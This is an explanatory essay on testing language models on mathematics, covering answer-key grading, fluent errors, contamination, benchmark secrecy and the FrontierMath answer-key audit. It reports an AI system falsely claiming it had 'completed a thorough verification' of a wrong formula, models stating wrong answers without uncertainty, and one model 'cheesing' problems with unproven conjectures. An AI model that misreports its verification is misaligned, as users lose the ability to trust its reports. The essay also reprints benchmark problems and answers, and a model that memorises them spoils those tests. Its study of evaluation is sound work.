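# Testing language models on mathematics with known answers, and grading fluent wrong work

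## What a test with known answers is, and why the known answer makes marking easy

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People usually test one on mathematics the way a school tests students, by setting it problems whose answers they already have and comparing its replies with those answers. A fixed set of problems together with a procedure for marking the replies is called a *benchmark*. Because the set is fixed, anyone can compare the scores of different models, including older ones.

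The *reference answer*, or answer key, is the answer the tester marks against. Most mathematical benchmarks use *final-answer grading*, in which the marker checks the final result, such as a number or a formula, and ignores the reasoning before it.

A marker can pass wrong work, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail right work, which is a *false rejection*. False acceptances are easy to make when marking language models, because the models often produce *fluent errors*, which are wrong answers or arguments that read as clearly and confidently as right ones. A student's written work, by contrast, tends to show when the student is lost.

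### Counting the divisors of 360

Take the problem "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The known answer is 24. Suppose a model replies, "The prime factorisation of 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5. The exponents are 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying the exponents gives the number of divisors, so 360 has exactly 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 positive divisors."

Only one step in this reply is wrong, and it comes in the middle, in the same even tone as the rest. The factorisation and exponents are correct, the standard method does use the exponents, and 3 × 2 × 1 is 6.

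A marker with the key compares 6 with 24 and moves on. That marker need not know what a prime is.

A user who doesn't already know how many divisors 360 has must do more work to check the model's answer. One way is to use the theory, though a user who can do that probably didn't need to ask the model. Every divisor of 360 has the form 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ, where a runs from 0 to 3, b from 0 to 2 and c from 0 to 1. That makes four choices for a, three for b and two for c, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. The model's rule leaves out the exponent zero, so it counts only the six divisors that are divisible by 2, 3 and 5 (30, 60, 90, 120, 180 and 360). The argument sounds plausible partly because it counts those six correctly.

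The user could also recompute the answer by listing the divisors of 360 in pairs, 1 with 360, 2 with 180, and so on up to 18 with 20, which gives twelve pairs. This takes a couple of minutes for 360 but is infeasible for a number with two hundred digits.

The easiest way to catch the mistake is a sanity check. The numbers from 1 to 6 all divide 360, and so does 360 itself, so 360 has at least seven divisors and 6 cannot be right. That takes seconds, but the user has to think of a check that catches this particular mistake, and a reasonable check can miss it. For example, divisors pair off unless the number is a perfect square, and 360 is not a square, so the count must be even. Since 6 is even, this check doesn't reveal the error.

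The same thing happens in real work, with harder mathematics. In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) describes using two commercial AI systems to extend some results on the error of a numerical integration rule. Bui-Thanh needed a general formula for integrating by parts n times. One system replied that it had "completed a thorough verification" and gave what it called the fully correct formula, but the formula was missing factorials. There was no answer key to compare it with, so finding the error meant checking the algebra. The second system, given the same question, got the formula right.

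For a later step, Bui-Thanh began with a small known-answer test. Two students had spent about ten weeks working out the constants for n = 2 and n = 3 by hand, so Bui-Thanh had one of the systems derive those before asking it for n = 4 and n = 5. The system had already seen the students' solution, which made the test weaker. Bui-Thanh verified the answers for 4 and 5 separately, and they were correct.

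### Matching in place of understanding

An answer key lets a short program mark a solution by checking whether two strings match, the model's final answer and the correct one. The program marks every answer the same way, however many there are. Marking without a key means deciding whether an argument is valid, which takes someone who could more or less have produced it.

Known answers save a lot of marking work on a benchmark as large as GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark, and researchers still use it. The problems take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical item, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April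 and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total, 72. Paid workers wrote the problems, other workers solved them, and a problem went into the set if the two answers agreed.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train a second model to recognise correct solutions, which required a large number of labelled examples. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. That produced 750,000 solutions, more than any team of mathematicians could have read, but nobody had to read them because only the final answers were checked. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct.

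Later work kept the format and its drawback. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which presented Google's mathematical model Minerva, counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key, "independent of the quality of the chain-of-thought preceding it" (the chain of thought is the model's written working). The same experiments had Minerva solve a single problem up to 256 times and took the most common final answer as its reply, which is only practical if a program can read the answers. The marking of GSM8K has hardly changed since. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), a program finds the last number in the model's text and gives the mark if that number equals the key exactly.

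Such a program does not check the argument. If the model had written that 360 has 24 divisors because 360 ÷ 15 = 24, it would have earned full marks. The program also relies on the key, so a mistake in the key makes it reject right answers. It can misread the reply too. Under the last-number rule, a model that wrote "360 has 24 divisors, which fall into 12 pairs" would lose the mark, because the program would pick out 12. A match also does not show whether the model worked out the answer or was trained on the problem.

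Final-answer grading is still worthwhile despite these weaknesses. It marks a fluent solution wrong whenever the final answer is wrong, however well the rest reads, and many fluent errors end in a wrong answer. It misgrades a solution only when the answer is right but the argument is wrong, or the reverse, or when there is a mistake in the answer key or in the comparison with it.

### From contest problems to research mathematics

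*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder test than GSM8K a few months before GSM8K appeared. Its 12,500 problems come from American high-school competitions, including the AIME, an invitational exam for contestants who do well in the first round. A program can easily mark competition problems because each ends in a single short answer. MATH also puts the final answer inside a box command, where a program can find it, and sets rules for matters such as how to write a fraction, so that each answer is written in only one way.

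The models of the day scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students tried a sample of 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the models' scores and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach even 40%. They concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

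Their paper is also an early record of fluent error. The models wrote solutions that were "coherent and on-topic even when incorrect", and sometimes a wrong solution ended with the correct answer. The task in one problem is to find the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive numbers with a > b and ab = 8. A correct solution rewrites the expression as (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which is never less than 8. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, set s = a + b, misapplied a standard inequality, arrived at s²/2 + 2s² and claimed that this equals 8. The program marks this solution correct because its final answer matches the key.

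GPT-2's confidence in its answers gave some signal of whether they were right, but far too little to replace an answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues measured that confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the pieces of its answer, and it was often close to 100%. A right answer picked at random had higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random 68.8% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

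The pessimism about scores did not last. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 a specialised version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed 90% on MATH, and that QwQ, a model anyone could download, had matched it. Frieder and colleagues were less satisfied with the marking, because a right-or-wrong mark doesn't show how a failed solution went wrong, which is much of what matters to anyone hoping to use a model as a research assistant.

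Marking by hand does supply that information. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt. It used 709 prompts, including exercises from graduate textbooks, olympiad problems, integrals, proofs with pieces removed and a sample from the MATH dataset. Many call for a proof, which no program could compare with an answer key. The raters were mathematicians among the paper's authors, with qualifications from a master's degree to a professorship, and the more senior raters marked the answers to the harder prompts.

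They scored each reply from 1 to 5 and added codes for the kind of error, such as a missing step or a circular argument. Their guide to the scale uses prime divisors as examples. The prime divisors of 111 are 3 and 37, so a reply of "8 and 6" earns a 2 (the model understood the question but got it entirely wrong), while "3 and 6" earns a 3. The prime divisors of 222 are 2, 3 and 37, and a reply that leaves out the 2 earns a 4. One of the guide's answer keys is wrong. It lists the prime divisors of 30030 as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and gives a reply containing 13 as an example of a wrong statement, but 30030 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13.

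The 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 3.20, and GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a subset of 170 prompts. The exercise produced 1,636 ratings and took several hundred hours of expert time, including the time spent devising the prompts. By comparison, Cobbe and colleagues used a program to produce 750,000 marks.

Those models are no longer in use and their averages are out of date, but the observation about their tone has lasted. The models "almost never expressed any form of uncertainty", even when the output was completely wrong. In one exercise ChatGPT had to prove that if two sets A and B are compact, so is the set A + B of all sums of their elements. (In the plane, compact means closed and bounded.) It replied that the statement was false and gave a counterexample, two line segments whose sum is a filled square, which it wrongly said was not compact. The segments are valid choices and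 their sum is correct, so a student reading quickly might well accept that the textbook was wrong.

ChatGPT's answers to some olympiad problems did include a statement that the question was hard, and the raters recorded lower confidence for those answers. Frieder and colleagues also asked Codex, another OpenAI model, whether two statements were equivalent. Codex answered that it thought so but was not sure, while ChatGPT had answered the same question with a plain yes. One exchange is weak evidence for a difference between models, but it does suggest that the even tone was more a trait of particular systems than a necessity.

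As scores on MATH approached the top, testers moved to newer and harder problems, first from recent contest papers such as each year's AIME and then from research-level mathematics. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is a set of several hundred unpublished problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. These problems are far harder than the one about Natalia's clips, but they use the same kind of marking. Under the rules of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model submits a few lines of code that return its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

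On that first version of Tier 4, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, in a run with network errors, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%. On the second version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI calls the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. That is fair for the best models, since a model better than Astra could score at most 2.4 points higher, but the set still separates Astra from Opus 5.

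Epoch AI has turned to unsolved problems now that models have nearly exhausted the hardest tests with known answers. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved as of August 2026. AI systems had already settled several open problems by then, but Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that those demonstrations don't amount to a systematic study, so they give every model the same problems and a budget of $300 for each. Because there are no known answers to mark against, a model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in the official run, and the other four models solved none.

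Lean makes the marking automatic again, but it requires much more work from the model. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Epoch AI notes that the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove from first principles a deep result that the prose proof could cite.

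## Choosing problems whose answers can be checked and not guessed

Because proofs in Lean take so much work, most test-builders still look for problems with short answers. They want answers that a program can check and that a model is unlikely to reach without doing the mathematics. Meeting both requirements is hard because the simplest answers to check are often the easiest to guess.

### The form of the answer

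Whole-number answers are the simplest to check. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by exact match, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes. Contest setters convert other kinds of answer to this form. If the natural answer is a fraction, they have contestants write it as m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. If it is a very large number, they ask for the remainder when it is divided by 1,000.

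The words "in lowest terms" make the answer unique. Without them, a contestant could add the numerator and denominator of either 2/3 or 4/6 and get 5 or 10. Other problems need the same care. "Find a number with exactly 24 divisors" has several right answers, including 360 and 420, so a program with 360 as its key would reject a correct answer of 420. Asking for the smallest such number makes 360 the only right answer.

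Accepting formulas and sets as answers lets a benchmark builder cover more mathematics than numbers alone. A formula is usually harder to guess than a number because it has to hold for every value of its variables, but models can write the same formula in many ways, which makes answers harder to compare. With a set of solutions, one missing or extra member makes the answer wrong. That discourages guessing, but a model that finds three of four solutions gets the same zero as one that finds none.

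A test builder can also write a program to check the model's answer instead of using an answer key. This allows problems with several correct answers, such as "Find a number with exactly 24 divisors", where the program can confirm either 360 or 420 by counting divisors. The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, placing 20 points on a 10 × 10 grid so that no three lie on a line takes some searching, but a program only has to check 1,140 groups of three.

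Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* programme includes Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check. As Epoch AI notes, this means nobody has to review a model's proof. The format restricts the subject matter, because a program can test an example but usually can't test a claim that none exists. The pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most problems that a program could check.

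### Right numbers without the argument

Random guessing almost never works on the AIME. A model that picked answers at random would solve an average of 0.03 problems out of the 30 in the two 2025 papers, but models have better ways to guess.

One example is the problem "How many subsets of {1, 2, ..., 12} contain no two consecutive numbers?" The intended solution splits the subsets by whether they contain 12. Those without 12 are the valid subsets of {1, ..., 11}. Those with 12 cannot contain 11, so removing 12 leaves a valid subset of {1, ..., 10}. Each count is therefore the sum of the two before it. The counts for {1} and {1, 2} are 2 and 3, and continuing to {1, ..., 12} gives 377.

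A solver can reach 377 without any of that. Counting the subsets by hand for the first four cases gives 2, 3, 5 and 8, which anyone who knows the Fibonacci numbers will recognise, and continuing the sequence to its twelfth term gives 377. A short program can also try all 4,096 subsets in a fraction of a second. The marker sees the same answer whichever method the solver used. Replacing 12 with 1,000 makes it impossible to try every subset, but spotting the pattern still works.

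Patterns sometimes mislead. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside it, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The obvious guess for six points is 32, but the answer is 31. To catch solvers who guess from the pattern, a test builder can look for problems like this one, although a solver who draws the picture and counts will still get it right.

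Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a study that xAI paid for, found that Grok 4 was good at involved computations but tended to use "low-level grinds" rather than cleverer approaches.

### FrontierMath's defences

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath with guessing in mind. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, describe how more than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it. Each answer is an exact whole number or a mathematical object, such as a matrix or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Every problem also has to be "guessproof", which means that a solver who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of hitting the answer. Other mathematicians review each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and look for shortcuts. (They missed a good deal, and Epoch AI had to correct many of the problems in 2026.)

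In one of the public samples, for example, the solver has to construct a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. More than one polynomial does this, so the problem also requires p to have only odd powers of x, real coefficients, a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁹ and a coefficient of −19 on x. Only one polynomial meets all these conditions, and the solver submits its value at x = 19, which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

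Nobody will guess that number. The polynomial p behind it satisfies p(2 cos θ) = 2 cos 19θ, and the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into the line x = y and nine ellipses. The answer is p(19), which can be computed with a sequence that starts with 2 and 19. Each later term is 19 times the previous term minus the one before that, so the third term is 19 × 19 − 2 = 359. The eighteenth term after 19 is p(19).

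A solver can still answer this problem without a full proof. The polynomial is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, a standard example of the behaviour in question, and a solver who remembers that can go straight to the arithmetic. They can skip proving that no other polynomial meets the conditions, which requires a substantial theorem.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* requires a model to submit its answer as a Python function called answer(). The function takes no inputs, must finish within 30 seconds, and must return an object of a type specified to the model in advance. Submitting code lets the model give a number too long to write out. The model can also run Python code to test ideas while working on the problem. It is instructed to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the mark depends only on what the function returns.

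These rules seem to prevent lucky guesses. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a test on ten problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed in all of 32 attempts. The researchers ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each problem, and it solved none of them. If each attempt had even a 1% chance of a lucky guess, about ten of the thousand would have succeeded.

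A model can also reach a right answer by educated guessing. Epoch AI had fourteen mathematicians read 29 records of o3-mini-high, an earlier OpenAI model, working on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the records ended in a right answer. In one of them, the model arrived at a correct conjecture informally and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing", and it happened in a substantial minority of the thirteen, although more often than not the model solved the problem as the author intended.

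About three quarters of the 29 records also contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Only 16 of the 29 ended in a wrong answer, so at least a few records with hallucinations must have ended in a right one. OpenAI ran the tests and supplied the records, so the records may not be typical even of that model.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later, more legitimate shortcut on a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the literature because the problems themselves are not public. A mathematician could reasonably use the preprint too, but the problem no longer tested what its author intended.

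### Turning a proof into a short answer

Much of mathematics consists of proofs, so a benchmark builder who wants short answers has to find a number to ask for. The FrontierMath sample asks for the value of a polynomial at one point. Another common method is to ask for the best possible constant.

One MATH problem asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where ab = 8 and a > b > 0. Because it asks only for the number and not for a proof, a solver can find the answer by experiment. Trying a = 5 gives about 8.11, a = 6 gives about 8.10, and a = 5.5 gives about 8.0005. Most people would then write down 8 without doing the only hard part, which is showing that no choice of a and b gives a smaller value.

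ArXivMath does the same kind of conversion with new research. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe building it from papers newly posted on arXiv, a website where mathematicians share work before journals publish it. A language model reads the abstracts and discards around 95% of the papers. It reads each remaining paper in full and writes one question with an answer. The model then checks that the paper supports the answer, that the answer is unique, that the question includes every definition a solver needs, and that the wording doesn't reveal the answer. A person reviews the remaining questions. One edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human work.

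One question from August 2026 is about harmonic functions on a solid ball of radius 1, which describe, for example, steady temperatures inside it. The function must be smooth up to the surface and not zero everywhere. The solver must find the upper limit on the area of the part of the surface where the function and its gradient are both zero. Justifying an answer requires a proof that covers every such function. A model with no proof can still guess one of the two extreme values, 0 or 4π, which is the area of the whole surface.

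Theorems that don't involve a quantity are harder to convert into problems with checkable answers. A benchmark builder can turn them into yes-or-no questions, but a model that guesses at random will get about half of those right.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, objects to the whole format in van Doorn and Buzzard's *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's message board. He compares the format to a compression algorithm in which one number has to stand for a proof and guarantee that the model's long reasoning was correct. He suggests that Epoch AI was offering $7,500 per problem because such problems are so hard to write. He also cites the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that guessing an answer can be much easier than proving it. Buzzard thinks FrontierMath scores exaggerated what the models could do, and that a fair test would grade proofs,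 since proofs are what mathematicians produce. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) add in *MathArena* that most practical uses of models in mathematics require a proof or an explanation.

Epoch AI concedes part of this. In an article on its interviews with four mathematicians, it wrote that solving FrontierMath problems is "not quite the same as constructing original proofs", but it considered the benchmark a significant step forward in tracking progress. Buzzard offers a practical defence in the same discussion. When another participant proposed a test of about 1,000 proofs, he answered that marking them consistently would be difficult and very expensive, because people would have to do it.

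Later results give the objection some support. On the September 2026 edition of ArXivMath, which tests whether models can find answers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1%. The ranking reversed on a companion test in which models must write proofs in Lean, where Opus scored 47.2% and Sol scored 35.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Opus did better on the second test because it is better at writing code, in which case the reversal would be weak evidence about mathematical reasoning.

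### Keeping the problems unseen

A problem whose answer can't be guessed is still a poor test if the problem or its answer was in the model's training data. Testers call this *contamination*. It can also happen less directly, when a developer builds several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a public benchmark.

Early checks for contamination used new problems that resembled the old ones. For GSM1k, a 2024 project, people wrote about a thousand school word problems in the style of GSM8K. A model that did much worse on the new set had probably seen the old one. Some models did worse, while the strongest at the time scored about the same on both sets. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8K problems into templates, so a program could change Natalia's 48 friends to 52 and the answer from 72 to 78. Scores tended to fall when only the numbers changed.

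Both projects are now mostly of historical interest, since the best models get nearly full marks on school problems. Balunovic and colleagues also see a limit to changing the numbers in a problem, whatever its difficulty. The same reasoning still solves the new version, so a model that remembers the original solution keeps some of its advantage.

MathArena tests models on problems from contests that have just taken place. Contest organisers already take care to set original problems, and MathArena runs models on them within hours or at most a few days, before a developer could have trained on them.

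Balunovic and colleagues checked older scores by comparing how models did on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, and on AIME 2025. One year's paper can be easier than another's, so they adjusted for difficulty using human contestants' results. For example, if a model's 2025 score would have put a student in the top tenth that year, they expected its 2024 score to be the one that put a student in the top tenth in 2024.

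Many models beat that expectation on the 2024 AIME, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, a version of the downloadable model that had done so well on MATH, beat it by about 40, which is a reason to be wary of its MATH score too. A paper that is easier for people may not be easier for models by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't prove contamination in any one model. But the gap was much smaller on the HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Its problems are less famous and so less likely to be in training data, which makes contamination the best explanation for the AIME results.

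Even new contests can contain problems that were already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found 8 of the 30 AIME problems, and one HMMT problem, in a similar form. Most were easy and did not affect the overall results. A contest also becomes less useful as newer models are trained. *USA* still used the 2025 AIME in September 2026, nineteen months after students sat it, and notes that the contest's recency helps only with models whose training data ends before the problems appeared.

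By late 2025 GPT-5 was averaging 91.3% across four of the contests, and Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired all the contest benchmarks because of saturation and worries about contamination. ArXivMath applies the same idea to research. A new edition comes out most months, and each is used for three months. Models are tested without internet access because the source papers are public. Dekoninck and colleagues report that each model almost always scores about the same on editions from before and after its release, which suggests that contamination has little effect.

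A question taken from a new paper may be answerable from older work. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the makers of ArXivMath reviewed 20 questions from an early version, 30% were potentially answerable from earlier work that the papers cited. The current procedure checks for this. Other test makers get problems directly from mathematicians. Benchmarks in Leipzig has 100 research-level questions from 49 contributors, each with a unique answer, and First Proof uses problems whose proofs the contributors had not yet published.

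The remaining option is to keep the problems secret. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians who wrote them had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and discuss the problems only on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Secrecy lets a benchmark's builder use the same problems for years and let models search the web, but Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check the results. It is also expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam, a private set covering dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

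### Who may see the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private test that would measure OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the statements and all the solutions except 50 that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

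Epoch AI was slow to disclose this. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it received only after announcing the benchmark, shortly before OpenAI presented its model o3. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems and could see the solutions. It could have told the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, recounts that after the arrangement became public, the two organisations said a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI kept to it.

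The held-back problems offer an indirect check, because OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has if they benefited from its access. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, before the 2026 corrections, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. This 10-point gap is consistent with a benefit from access, but with only 53 problems held back, a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, so it could have worked out the solutions itself.

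Tier 4 makes a cleaner comparison, because Epoch AI held back both the statements and the solutions of 20 of its 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those 20 and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see. That gap isn't statistically significant either, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if access had helped. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI had never seen five of them.

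## Checking the answer key

Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the FrontierMath problems OpenAI could see with its results on the rest, but the benchmark contained many errors at the time. In June 2026, Epoch AI finished an audit in which it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems.

An answer key can be wrong because the problem's author made a mistake in the working, or solved the problem correctly but mistyped the answer. The author may also have left a condition out of the statement, so that the key is for a slightly different problem from the one given to the model. Testers can't tell from the score alone that a key is wrong.

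### The effect on scores

Suppose a model correctly solves a fraction a of the problems, and a fraction e of the answer keys is wrong. If the wrong keys are spread evenly across easy and hard problems, and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, it scores about a(1 − e). With 10% of the keys wrong, a model that solves 90% of the problems scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and a perfect solver scores 0.90.

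| True accuracy | Score with 10% wrong keys | Score with 42% wrong keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | 58% |
| 90% | 81% | 52% |
| 80% | 72% | 46% |

The gap between the last two models shrinks from 10 points to 9 when 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, and to about 6 when 42% are wrong. On a benchmark of a few hundred problems, chance alone can move a score by several points, so a narrower gap is harder to detect.

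Errors in the answer key distort comparisons most when models score near the top of the scale. If one model gets 1% of problems wrong and another gets 3% wrong, the second makes three times as many mistakes. But if 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the models score about 94% and 92%, and the second appears to make only a third more mistakes than the first.

The formula needs another term if models sometimes match the wrong keys. A model that matches a share m of the wrong keys scores a(1 − e) + me. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 90% of the problems and never matches a wrong key scores 81%. A weaker model that solves 85% but matches half the wrong keys scores higher, at 76.5% + 5% = 81.5%.

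### The FrontierMath audit

Mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before it went into the benchmark. To find out how much they had missed, Epoch AI arranged second reviews of 35 early problems, which Elliot Glazer and colleagues describe in the benchmark's technical paper. The second reviewers found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Epoch AI put the error rate at about 1 in 20, which it called comparable to the rates in other major benchmarks. It later said its original estimate was 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and faulty checking programs as well as wrong answers. Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6%, but adding the six problems with missing assumptions would raise the rate to 23%, so Epoch AI presumably treated most of those as harmless.

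In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, but assumed 10% to be cautious. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch guessed that rerunning them indefinitely would not raise that above 70%. Subtracting this 70% and the 10% allowed for errors left 20% of the problems, which Epoch judged to be probably out of reach for the models of the time.

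In January 2026 Epoch AI found more errors, this time in two Tier 4 problems. One problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade old answers, and five configurations of OpenAI's models each gained a mark. The other had a mistake in its statement. Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two of them solved the new version. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each mark was worth about two percentage points.

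On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), leaving 338 in the benchmark.

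Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on the audit, abvx writes that many seem to have been lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions transferred incorrectly into the checking code. The commentary adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of them. This account is second-hand, but it fits with Epoch AI being able to repair 135 of the 147 problems.

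A small error in the answer key can make a problem useless. In the FrontierMath sample about the polynomial of degree 19, the coefficient of x is −19 and the solver submits the polynomial's value at 19. If the author had typed +19 into the checking code, the key would have been too large by 722. Only the last three digits of a 25-digit number would have changed, but every correct answer would have been marked wrong.

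A reviewer could easily read a sound argument and miss a wrong sign in its last line. The early estimate may also have been low because the problems authors wrote later were worse than the first ones. Bad luck in the choice of 35 problems is not a good explanation, because if 42% of the full set was faulty, a sample of 35 should contain about 15 faulty problems.

Scores rose for every model on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. Epoch AI reported 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 for Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about half of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4. The formula suggests that much of the difference on Tiers 1–3 came from the corrections, though Fable 5 is also a newer model. If a third of the problems in those tiers were impossible to get right, a score of 50% corresponds to a true accuracy of 75%. Epoch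 AI changed or removed 43% of the problems there, and if all of those were impossible, the true accuracy would be about 87%. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives only about 60%, so most of Fable 5's lead there looks real.

The audit also undermines the October 2025 forecast. By then, models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and the audit found that 57% of the problems in those tiers needed no correction. The match is partly coincidence, since models must have failed some sound problems and solved some with minor errors. But many of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably just faulty.

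The ten problems that GPT-5 failed in all of its 132 attempts came from the same pool of problems that no model had solved. Some of them probably had wrong answer keys. If so, the failures are weaker evidence that FrontierMath resists educated guessing, because a correct guess on those problems would have been marked wrong.

The new Tier 4 keys seem much more accurate. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched the keys on 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), so at most one of those keys can be wrong, unless Astra gave the same wrong answer as the key.

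### Word problems and Humanity's Last Exam

Difficulty doesn't fully explain bad answer keys, because GSM8K's school word problems had them too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to make "platinum" versions with as few errors and ambiguities as possible. They wanted to know whether models that scored near the maximum were reliable on easy questions. A tester can't determine this when the last few failures may be due to errors in the answer key.

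The GSM8K-Platinum team ran several leading models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and read all 219 that at least one model had failed. They kept 99 unchanged, corrected the answers to 10 and removed 110, largely for ambiguous wording. About 9% of the test set was therefore faulty, and simply changing the answer key would not have fixed most of those problems.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 mistakes on the original test. On the platinum version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. At least 43 of Claude's original mistakes must have been on the 120 faulty problems, compared with at most 38 of Llama's. The two models had looked equally good because Llama, the weaker one, matched faulty answers in the key more often. Vendrow and colleagues concluded that wrong labels had hidden real failures, and that leading models still got some elementary word problems wrong.

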